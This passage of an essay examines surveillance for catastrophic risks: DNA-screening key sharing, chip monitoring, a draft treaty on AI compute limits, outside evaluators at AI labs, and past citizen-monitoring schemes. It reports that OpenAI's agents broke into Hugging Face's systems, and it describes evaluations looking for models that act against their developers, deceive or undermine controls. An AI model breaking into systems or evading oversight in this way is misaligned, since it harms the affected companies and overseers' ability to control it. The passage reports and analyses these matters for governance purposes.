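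If each of five holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would make abuse much less likely, but any one of them could then stop the system. If each holder had a 10 per cent chance of being offline, a system that needs all five would be unavailable about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for one that needs any three.

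These figures assume that the holders are independent. If one government can give orders to all five, and has a 10 per cent chance of turning bad, the chance of abuse is 10 per cent however many keys there are. A three-of-five rule therefore requires that no single government can give orders to more than two holders.

Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping coded records of past orders and sharing the old keys among trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the DNA an attacker used, and the risk of being traced might deter some attackers. But the records would stay private only as long as the keyholders resisted pressure to open them for lesser crimes.

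### Managed access

Inspectors can accept similar limits without any cryptography. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may not refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through a procedure called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that chemical tests show only whether listed substances are present, a limit much like the one Peterson wanted for public sensors. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

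A host can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them. If five of a site's 100 buildings contain evidence and the inspectors choose 20 at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of entering at least one of the five. If only one building contains evidence, the chance is 20 per cent. The method is much better at finding a large programme than one confined to a single building.

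Nobody knows how well these rules would work against a determined cheat, because no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and managed access gives a guilty host some room to hide evidence.

### Monitoring built into chips

Governments could also build monitoring into the chips that train AI systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could report their use or location, or stop working without a valid licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn in the paper that such chips could leak trade secrets and military information. Even the fear of leaks might make developers race harder to stay ahead of rivals. A monitoring agency might also gain control over which AI work people could do, and its powers would attract hackers and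 spies even if its own staff never misused them.

They cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency designed it in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting government agencies with legal authority listen in. It was never widely adopted because of concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses. The government had split each chip's key between two agencies, but both were in the executive branch. The encryption method was secret, which limited what outsiders could check, but in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the feature that gave the government access.

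O'Gara and colleagues would limit monitoring to the most dangerous hardware. They cite an estimate that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were advanced data-centre AI chips. They discuss monitoring only where the possible harm is so great that no later penalty would be enough. They also suggest publishing the design of the monitoring features, letting courts review officials' decisions, and making chips accept only updates that several countries have approved.

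A chip could also enforce an agreed rule by itself, without sending data to anyone. This would protect privacy better than reporting would, but it would not reduce the power of whoever sets the rule. An official who can refuse a licence can shut down a critic's computers without reading any files. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to design licences that several parties must issue together. They also acknowledge that many of their proposals would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices. Governments would then be tempted to monitor far more chips.

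### Who controls the list and the software

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic dangers while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provable" he means very strong guarantees, only some of them mathematical. It would have to preserve many kinds of privacy and the freedom to do most science. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. Courts, journalists and competitors probably explain much of the difference, and a police state could use the same data very differently.

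Nielsen offers no design, but he thinks surveillance systems could be much better. Existing ones usually have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, and often face no effective competition. SecureDNA does better on oversight and on dividing the work, but it still depends heavily on trust.

Much of that trust concerns the hazard list. To avoid advertising a newly discovered threat to attackers, scientists could add it without revealing it to the keyservers, the database or other contributors. But if nobody knows the whole list, nobody can check that everything on it belongs there. A government could add sequences used in research that it merely disliked. When Baum and colleagues wrote, every entry was a publicly known hazard, and a customer could see which one an order had matched. If an order were refused because of a secret entry, the customer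 would not know which entry to dispute.

Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it announced software to check photographs uploaded from iPhones against a coded list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would have learned about an account's matches only after their number passed a threshold. Critics warned that a government could make the company add political images to the list. Apple said it would refuse, and would use only entries supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. It abandoned the plan in 2022. Requiring two organisations would have protected against a rogue contributor, but less well against a government that could threaten to ban iPhones.

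Control of the software is more concentrated than control of the key. According to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), the foundation is the single root of trust. It generates the key, creates the master certificates and releases the software. A malicious update could copy customers' orders before they were disguised, and five honest keyholders would not notice. The rule that O'Gara and colleagues propose for chips would help here too, if suppliers' computers rejected any update unless several independent bodies had signed it.

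The keyservers also need to be more independent than they were in the prototype, which ran three of them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon, or a government able to compel it, might have gained access to all three. The project has tried to stay neutral in other ways. Its foundation is Swiss, its researchers include Americans and Chinese, and it took no government money. But these measures don't prevent a government from compelling the company that hosts the keyservers.

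Outsiders can check part of the system, because nearly all of its code is public. Sherman and colleagues read that code and found a flaw, which has since been fixed, but they did not see the software that monitors for misuse, which is not public. As with public sensors, someone would have to check that the installed version matches the published one. Independent groups could build the program from the public code and compare it with the installed version after every update.

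Bostrom adds that a design flaw may appear only after a system has run normally for some time. He also warns that a system that works perfectly might inspire others to build versions without the same democratic safeguards. Trask and colleagues point out that the technology itself can enforce a harmful flow of information as precisely as a good one, so they advise asking "ideal for whom?"

### Keys and audits for citizens

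Members of the public could hold some of the keys. Trask and colleagues suggest this for smart electricity meters, whose readings can reveal when people are at home and which television channel they are watching. Consumer or privacy groups could share control of the data, because they would be unlikely to help the electricity company misuse it.

Two citizens' groups that hold keys have no veto if any three of the five keyholders can approve an action. If four must approve, the two groups can block an action by both refusing, but they could also halt DNA orders that hospitals need. A better arrangement would require three keyholders for everyday screening and four to change the software or add a new category of hazard. A police state could still jail or replace the citizens within its borders, so some of these groups would have to be abroad. Governments may be reluctant to give foreigners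 that power.

Citizens could also audit the hazard list without reading all of it. A panel chosen by lot, advised by a few vetted biologists, could inspect 50 random entries each year. If 10 per cent of the entries had nothing to do with dangerous organisms, the panel would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one entry in 1,000 was improper, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Random checks would therefore reveal widespread improper entries but would probably miss a few aimed at a particular laboratory. That laboratory would need a right to appeal to an independent reviewer who could read the entry that blocked its order.

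## How much monitoring rules on AI would need

Governments can control uranium by watching a few plants, but to control the imaginary kitchen weapon they would have to watch every home. AI has something in common with both. Training the largest models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which are a chokepoint much like enrichment plants. But developers learn to do more with the same chips every year, and an ordinary laptop can already run a small model. Whether limits on AI would lead to general surveillance depends largely on how strict the limits are and how long they have to last.

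### Why large training runs are visible

Developers train an AI model by using chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. O'Gara and colleagues write that the leading developers typically use more than 100,000 advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade.

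An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is about what 100,000 American homes use on average. A site with several such clusters needs hundreds of megawatts, and power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.

The chips also come from very few factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in them. Most AI chips depend on a production process that probably only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three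 companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which would give monitors more factories to watch.

To enforce a limit on training, a monitor would count arithmetic operations, known as FLOP (floating-point operations). The total is roughly

*C* = *N* × *S* × *u* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *S* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed they reach in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them at half speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. So a monitor who knows only that a large site exists can't tell whether it has broken a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and would need continuous records from inside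 the site.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rent out computers already hold most of the necessary information in their billing and usage data. Under one proposal, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A large training run also draws a lot of power steadily, so electricity use provides a rougher check.

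### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. Their paper includes a draft treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

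| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in advance, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

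The ban starts at a low level of compute. Developers used four to five times that much to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They also want the threshold low enough to allow for better methods, which get more out of the same compute.

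Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. The country would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

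Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check whether the results matched. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely.

The inspectors would also look for secret sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

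A serious weakness of these inspections is that the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may not refuse an inspection. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers to watch each other with their own spies and satellites, but smaller members would have no comparable protection.

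The treaty would also limit research, because a better method can make a model more capable without extra chips. It would ban or monitor work on better AI chips and work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. They could continue research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) has since listed 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. He concedes that some are not ready and others might prove undesirable.

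Whistleblowers would report on places that inspectors and satellites cannot see, such as military bases. Under the draft, countries could not punish them or their families, and contracts requiring silence would have no force. Members would offer them asylum and safe travel, which Rotblat's plan for citizen reporting also needed. The draft does not include rewards. Scher and colleagues say that governments could add them, but that some people might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

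Members of the public could supply information about violations but would have no vote on whether to inspect a site or punish anyone. The Executive Council would decide whether a country had broken the treaty, and could call for sanctions or stronger measures.

### A lighter alternative

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the narrower aim of checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. It first excludes as many as possible of the computers that could not support such a run, including personal computers. Inspectors would then concentrate on data centres.

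*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to check whether anyone has removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Suppliers' records, aerial photographs and social media posts could help reveal undeclared sites. Inspectors could also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

A stricter limit would mean more sites to find. Sixteen H100 chips would take two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ in the same time would take 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Few organisations could afford such a cluster, and it would be large enough that intelligence agencies might find it.

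A limit of 10²⁶ has some precedent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above that size until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The disadvantage is that the higher limit would permit models trained with 25 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. Someone who thinks such models are safe can accept much lighter monitoring than someone who shares MIRI's fears.

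### The dispute over global surveillance

Supporters of limits on compute say that inspectors would watch data centres rather than people. Even MIRI's strict draft exempts anyone with 16 H100s or fewer, and few individuals own more. Owners of large data centres could keep them. A company with a smaller cluster might have to move its chips to a larger site, but it could still use them over the internet, as many companies already do with rented computers.

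That is far less intrusive than Bostrom's proposal that everyone wear a camera around their neck, but data centres hold information about people who never go near them. Before approving a monitored training run, inspectors could examine all the training data, which might include medical and bank records. The draft would require their access to be logged and forbid them to take copies. These safeguards resemble structured transparency, except that the inspectors would see the raw data.

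The research limits would require surveillance of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. If investigators wrongly suspected one person in a thousand, they would suspect five of the technical staff, but 10,000 of ten million people. They could carefully interview five people, but investigating 10,000 would need something much closer to a national police operation.

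Critics also doubt that the technology for monitoring chips would work against a government determined to cheat. Software can distinguish AI training from other work when the data centre cooperates, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an unsolved problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. They would rely on inspectors at each site until then, so the treaty could start without the chips, though at greater cost.

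The harder objection is that monitoring would have to keep expanding. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Bullock and colleagues give a similar rate for language models, with the compute needed halving about every eight months since 2012. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft would then let anyone train it without approval. To keep the same protection, monitors would have to cut the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about one after two and a half.

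A count of training operations would also miss most of the improvement that comes from better use of a finished model. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of techniques such as giving a model software tools or more careful instructions. Most of these techniques improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, often for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

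Limits on training also come too late for a model that people can already download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A government that discovered a dangerous ability in a leading company's model might therefore have only a few months before anyone could download a similar one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that AI development could move beyond large sites.

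Scher and colleagues accept much of this, and it is their main reason for restricting research. They expect that without a ban, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are not sure that anyone could monitor them all, and they add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". To avoid monitoring everyone's computers, they propose closer surveillance of a few thousand researchers. Whether that works depends on whether a ban can stop new ideas. It might only slow them, in which case the treaty would delay by some years the choice between monitoring everyone's computers and leaving dangerous ones unmonitored.

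Governments might need to monitor how people use AI as well as how developers train it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly let people use them freely. That assumption is now weaker. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, though outside researchers concluded that it could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. To find forbidden research by AI, a monitor would have to examine what people asked their models to do. Many people confide in chatbots about their health, politics and marriages, so this would be surveillance in the ordinary sense, even if every computer involved was in a data centre.

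MIRI's team replies that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it, with very little public oversight. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some research. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness about how the system worked.

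The argument for the treaty depends on the forecast that companies are close to building a superintelligence. If they are, the treaty could prevent an enormous concentration of power; otherwise, it would create new powers to meet a distant danger. Control shared by only two governments is also less of a safeguard than it seems. Chinese courts, newspapers and voters place few limits on their government, and under the draft treaty that government would help decide what researchers everywhere may study.

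A long halt also becomes harder to enforce if chip production continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause. As each acquires more compute, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the halted leader, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and do not predict how long a real agreement would last, but they may help explain why MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production.

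### Who watches AI developers now

No international body counts training compute or inspects AI data centres under a treaty. By late November 2026, private groups invited by the developers were doing most of the close monitoring.

In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, ran a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

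The subject became more urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

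Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, including details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. A treaty monitor would need those compute and training details.

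In November METR reported, based on an earlier project, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

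OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

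Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports limits on the assessors' access to OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve the company before having a substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI can also remove confidential information from the assessors' reports before publication.

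These rules make it harder for evaluators to hear from the kind of insider that whistleblower schemes depend on. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo also secured the right to disclose the limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how much it could have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

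Governments have more power to compel answers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

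None of this limits how fast developers may go. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for tools to pace development, and anyone using them would need a trustworthy measure of how fast development is moving now. METR's work at Anthropic was an early attempt at such a measure, but it depended on the company's invitation.

### What the public can see for itself

People outside the industry can track large AI data centres without access to the sites. Epoch AI keeps a public record of them, based on satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements. Its researchers identify cooling equipment in the pictures and use it to estimate how much power a site can handle. Journalists and foreign governments can use the record to check what companies say about their projects.

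An outsider can use a site's power capacity to estimate the most computation it could put into training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 140-megawatt site could run 100,000 H100s. In 90 days at half speed, they could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 800 times MIRI's limit. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the estimate could be several times too low if the site uses them.

The pictures still do not reveal what a company is training at the site, or how. A citizen who wanted to help enforce a pause could therefore show that a company had the means to break it, but not that the company had done so.

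Satellite pictures are most useful for detecting very large secret projects. If a country declared ten large data centres and Epoch AI found an eleventh, its rivals would have good reason to ask for an inspection. Satellite pictures are little help with a cluster just above MIRI's limit, since 17 H100s use about 24 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary office building.

### The narrow corridor

A free society sits in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one. Whether it stays there depends partly on technology, and Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to strain that balance. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

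AGI could make a state despotic by letting it watch people more closely and automate decisions that officials now make using their own judgement. A state could also become too weak if AGI spread quickly to companies and other private groups. These groups might be able to do things the state could not prevent, and citizens might stop accepting the state's authority if the groups served them better.

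Without monitoring, a government might be unable to stop a private group from building something catastrophic. But if it monitored too much, it could use the search for forbidden AI as a reason to read everyone's conversations with chatbots. It might also exempt its own agencies from the rules and become the only body in the country with the most powerful AI.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, meaningful human control over automated decisions and new ways for citizens to take part in government. A legislature could apply the last recommendation to compute limits by requiring a public vote whenever monitors wanted to lower the threshold or inspect a new kind of machine. If the necessary compute kept falling by two-thirds a year, the votes would be frequent, and in each one people would decide whether to accept closer monitoring of computers like their own.

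## What happened when citizens watched

Citizen monitoring works only if people keep watching, recognise violations and get somebody to act on them. Governments and companies have asked the public to watch for smugglers, thieves and street criminals, and most of these schemes found very little. Citizens who watched soldiers and police officers have exposed some serious crimes, but this has only sometimes led to punishment.

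### Border cameras on the internet

In 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, promised to line the Mexican border with hundreds of cameras and show the pictures online, so that anyone could report people crossing illegally. State legislators refused to pay for it, so he used federal grants. From November 2008 the company BlueServo ran the website for a coalition of border sheriffs. In The New Inquiry's *The Virtual Watchers* (2016), the artist Joana Moll recalls signing up from Spain with a nonexistent email address.

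*Virtual border system ineffective, out of cash* (Grissom, 2009) reports that 124,933 people registered in the first year. The coalition had planned 200 cameras but had only 17 running, about one for every 70 miles of border. Viewers' reports led to 11 arrests, against a target of 1,200, and about 300 referrals to the federal Border Patrol. The program cost $1.99 million that year, which is about $181,000 per arrest, or about $6,400 if referrals are counted too.

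In the scheme's first month, viewers sent about 1,500 emails, which led to one drug seizure and about six referrals, according to Grissom's *Border cameras net 2 million hits, 1 drug bust, 6 illegal entries* (2008). If each result came from a separate email, about 0.5 per cent of the emails were useful. KVIA's *Citizens Can Monitor Texas-Mexico Border Online* (2008) counts 2,780 reports of suspicious activity in a four-week trial in November 2006. Those reports helped officers catch ten people, seize one load of drugs and interrupt one smuggling route, a success rate of about 0.4 per cent. These rates may understate the viewers' accuracy, because a correct report produced nothing if no deputy arrived in time.

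But many reports were useless. Grissom obtained about 3,900 reports and comments from one week in February 2009. Dozens of viewers said they could not tell people from animals. One reported an armadillo, another warned that a spider was crawling over the camera, and a third claimed to see men crossing the river with a bottle of tequila and a big hat.

Boredom was probably a bigger problem. Texas Tribune's *Broken Border, Part Four* (2009) cites an outside estimate that the site's monthly visitors fell from 12,000 in December 2008 to 151 in September 2009. BlueServo disputed this but would not release its own figures. A local sheriff said viewers typically watched for about ten minutes at a time. If all 151 had done so every day, and no two had watched the same camera at the same time, each of the 17 cameras would have had a viewer about 6 per cent of the time.

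After two years and $4 million, viewers had helped police make 26 arrests, according to Texas Tribune's *$153,800 Per Arrest*. By then Perry's office had dropped its arrest targets, and the coalition's director said the coalition should not have to collect such figures from the agencies that answered the calls. Two border sheriffs wanted nothing to do with the cameras. One of them, Omar Lucio, had seen smugglers load 1,000 pounds of marijuana into a car and drive away within 29 seconds.

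The New Inquiry gives a much higher total of 5,331 "interdictions" by the time the site closed in 2012 for lack of money, but does not define the term. It also puts the volunteers' effort at almost a million hours, which is nearly 190 hours of watching per interdiction even with the higher total.

Perry's office replied that the main aim was deterrence, which arrests do not measure. Some smugglers may have stayed away. But some viewers were in Mexico, so a smuggler could have logged in to see where the cameras pointed.

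Texas has since done much better with official watchers. In Operation Drawbridge, cameras on farms and ranches respond to movement, and officers check the pictures around the clock and alert nearby patrols. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Operation Drawbridge Helps Detect, Interdict Drug and Human Smuggling on Texas-Mexico Border* (2015) claims that the system detected 58,238 people in 2014 and that officers caught 29,361 of them, about half. These are the agency's own figures, and patrols might have caught some of those people without the cameras. The comparison still suggests that the public scheme failed because of its watchers and slow response, since cameras on the same border could find people.

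### Shoplifters and street crime

Internet Eyes, a British company, tried something similar in shops from October 2010. According to Deutsche Welle's *Online privacy* (2010), shopkeepers would pay £75 a month to have anonymous viewers watch their security cameras from home. A viewer who saw something suspicious pressed a button, which sent the shopkeeper a text message and a picture. The best spotters could win up to £1,000. Viewers also had to pay a small fee, which the company and the British data protection regulator had agreed on to discourage abuse.

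More than 1,000 viewers reported over 135 possible incidents in the first nine days. Issues Online's *Crowdsourcing crime prevention* later reported over 8,000 members and around 30 suspicious events a day, or about one per member every nine months. Neither count separates real thefts from mistakes, so neither shows how many alerts were useful.

Schneier (2010), in *The Difficulty of Surveillance Crowdsourcing*, expected the company to fail because shops are dull to watch and amateurs find shoplifting hard to recognise. He was largely right. Toeniskoetter (2016), in *Smile! You're on camera*, found only about 240 users left, watching a couple of dozen shops in Brazil. Barbara Morrow, one of the most loyal, was an 80-year-old retired shop manager in Northern Ireland who watched for about five hours a day. She earned at most $125 a month, or roughly 80 cents an hour, and said she just liked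 catching shoplifters.

The scheme also harmed at least one innocent person. Out-Law's *CCTV footage-watching website must encrypt streams, says ICO* reports that a video of someone doing ordinary shopping appeared on YouTube. Internet Eyes had not encrypted its pictures or kept full records of who watched them, so it could not identify the viewer who had copied the video. It agreed to fix both problems and to stop people watching cameras within 30 miles of their homes. The distance rule made it harder to spy on neighbours but also excluded the viewers most likely to know what was normal in a particular shop.

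In April 2018, the police in Newark, New Jersey, launched the Citizen Virtual Patrol, which let anyone online watch about 60 street cameras for free. New Jersey 101.5's *You can watch 50 Newark cameras for crime* reports that Panasonic donated the equipment. More than a year later, the program had over 10,000 users and up to 127 cameras, but HuffPost found that the police had no record of how many arrests or emergency calls had resulted. The city's public safety director, Anthony Ambrose, said investigators got more help from stored recordings than from people watching live.

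Ambrose credited the cameras with helping to cut crime in the city by 15 per cent. Another official said crime near the cameras had fallen by 9 per cent. If both figures cover the same period, crime fell less near the cameras than in the city as a whole, which does not support Ambrose's claim. The cameras may still have helped, because police tend to put them in places with stubborn crime problems.

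Civil liberties groups objected that Newark had given viewers no training in what counted as suspicious. Most of the city's residents are Black or Hispanic, and the police department was already under court supervision after federal investigators found that it had stopped and arrested Black people disproportionately. Anyone in the world could now watch those residents and call the police about them. Some residents saw the cameras as a way to watch the police as well. Sharon Redding, who worked with a local anti-violence group, told HuffPost that they let her see whether the police were dealing with crime.

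An earlier experiment in the same city paired cameras with a dedicated police response. In *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) randomly chose camera areas to receive an extra trained operator and two patrol cars that answered only that operator's calls. Violent crime and disorder fell in those areas compared with the others. The Citizen Virtual Patrol added thousands of watchers but no dedicated patrol cars.

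### Village televisions in China

China has made surveillance by residents part of a national system. In 2013 officials in Pingyi, a county in Shandong province, began installing cameras in towns and villages. The county had about a million residents and only about 300 police officers. By 2016 it had more than 28,500 of the cameras, or about one for every 35 residents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes special television boxes that let residents watch live footage at home and call the police by pressing a button. In 2015 the central government announced a national version called Sharp Eyes, after Mao Zedong's saying that "the people have sharp eyes".

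Local governments divide their areas into squares, and residents watch the cameras in their own square, so they are more likely than a stranger in another country to notice something odd. Examples in state media include residents reporting a collapsed manhole cover and a suspected pyramid-selling scheme, which the police said they broke up with warnings and fines. State media have good reason to choose successes, and nobody outside the government can calculate what share of residents' reports were correct.

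The central government pays for much of the system, though residents of the city of Linyi contributed 13 million yuan (about $2 million). Paying for cameras gives residents no control over how officials use the pictures. The South China Morning Post's *China's Sharp Eyes surveillance system puts the security focus on public shaming* describes a man in a Sichuan village being named over a loudspeaker and told to put out burning rubbish. A resident of Jiangsu province told Chinascope that cameras mainly serve to collect fines and maintain "social stability", and that people whom officials label "key personnel" may have several cameras outside their doors.

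Sharp Eyes lets residents call the police but not monitor them. If an officer beats someone in front of a village camera, neighbours may see it on television, but pressing the button would call other police officers. Joshua Rudolph and Dahlia Peterson, quoted by CSET, warn that the programme could help the state persecute dissent.

### The wrong men in Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon. Thousands of spectators had taken photographs, and users of the discussion site Reddit began searching them for suspects. They looked especially for men with large, dark bags, and circled several innocent men in the pictures. On 18 April the *New York Post* printed a front-page photograph of two of these men, one of them a teenager who had come to watch the race, under the headline "Bag Men".

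That evening the FBI released pictures of the real suspects, partly to stop the damage from such guesses. Some users then decided that one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing since March. The claim spread overnight on Reddit and Twitter, and strangers sent his family abusive messages. The bombers were two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. A few days later searchers found Tripathi's body in a river. He had apparently died before the bombing. Reddit apologised to his family.

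Nobody on the forum identified either bomber before the FBI released the pictures. The clue it relied on, a large, dark bag, was too common. If 10,000 people appeared in the photographs and one in 50 carried such a bag, there would have been 200 suspects for two bombers. Agreement between users was weak evidence because they had read each other's theories. The forum had plenty of photographs and volunteers, but its users could not question anybody, examine fragments of the bombs or hold back a name until someone had checked it.

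Ordinary people did help to catch the brothers, each by reporting one definite, first-hand fact to people who could act on it. Jeff Bauman, who lost both legs in the attack, described a man he had noticed beside him. A driver the brothers had kidnapped escaped and called the police, who could then track his car. A resident of nearby Watertown noticed that someone had disturbed the cover of his boat, looked inside and found Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.

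### Police with cameras on their chests

Body cameras are the best-studied way of recording officials. They test an assumption behind sousveillance, that officials behave better when they know someone may later see what they did. They are not strictly citizen monitoring, though, because the police usually own the cameras and keep the recordings.

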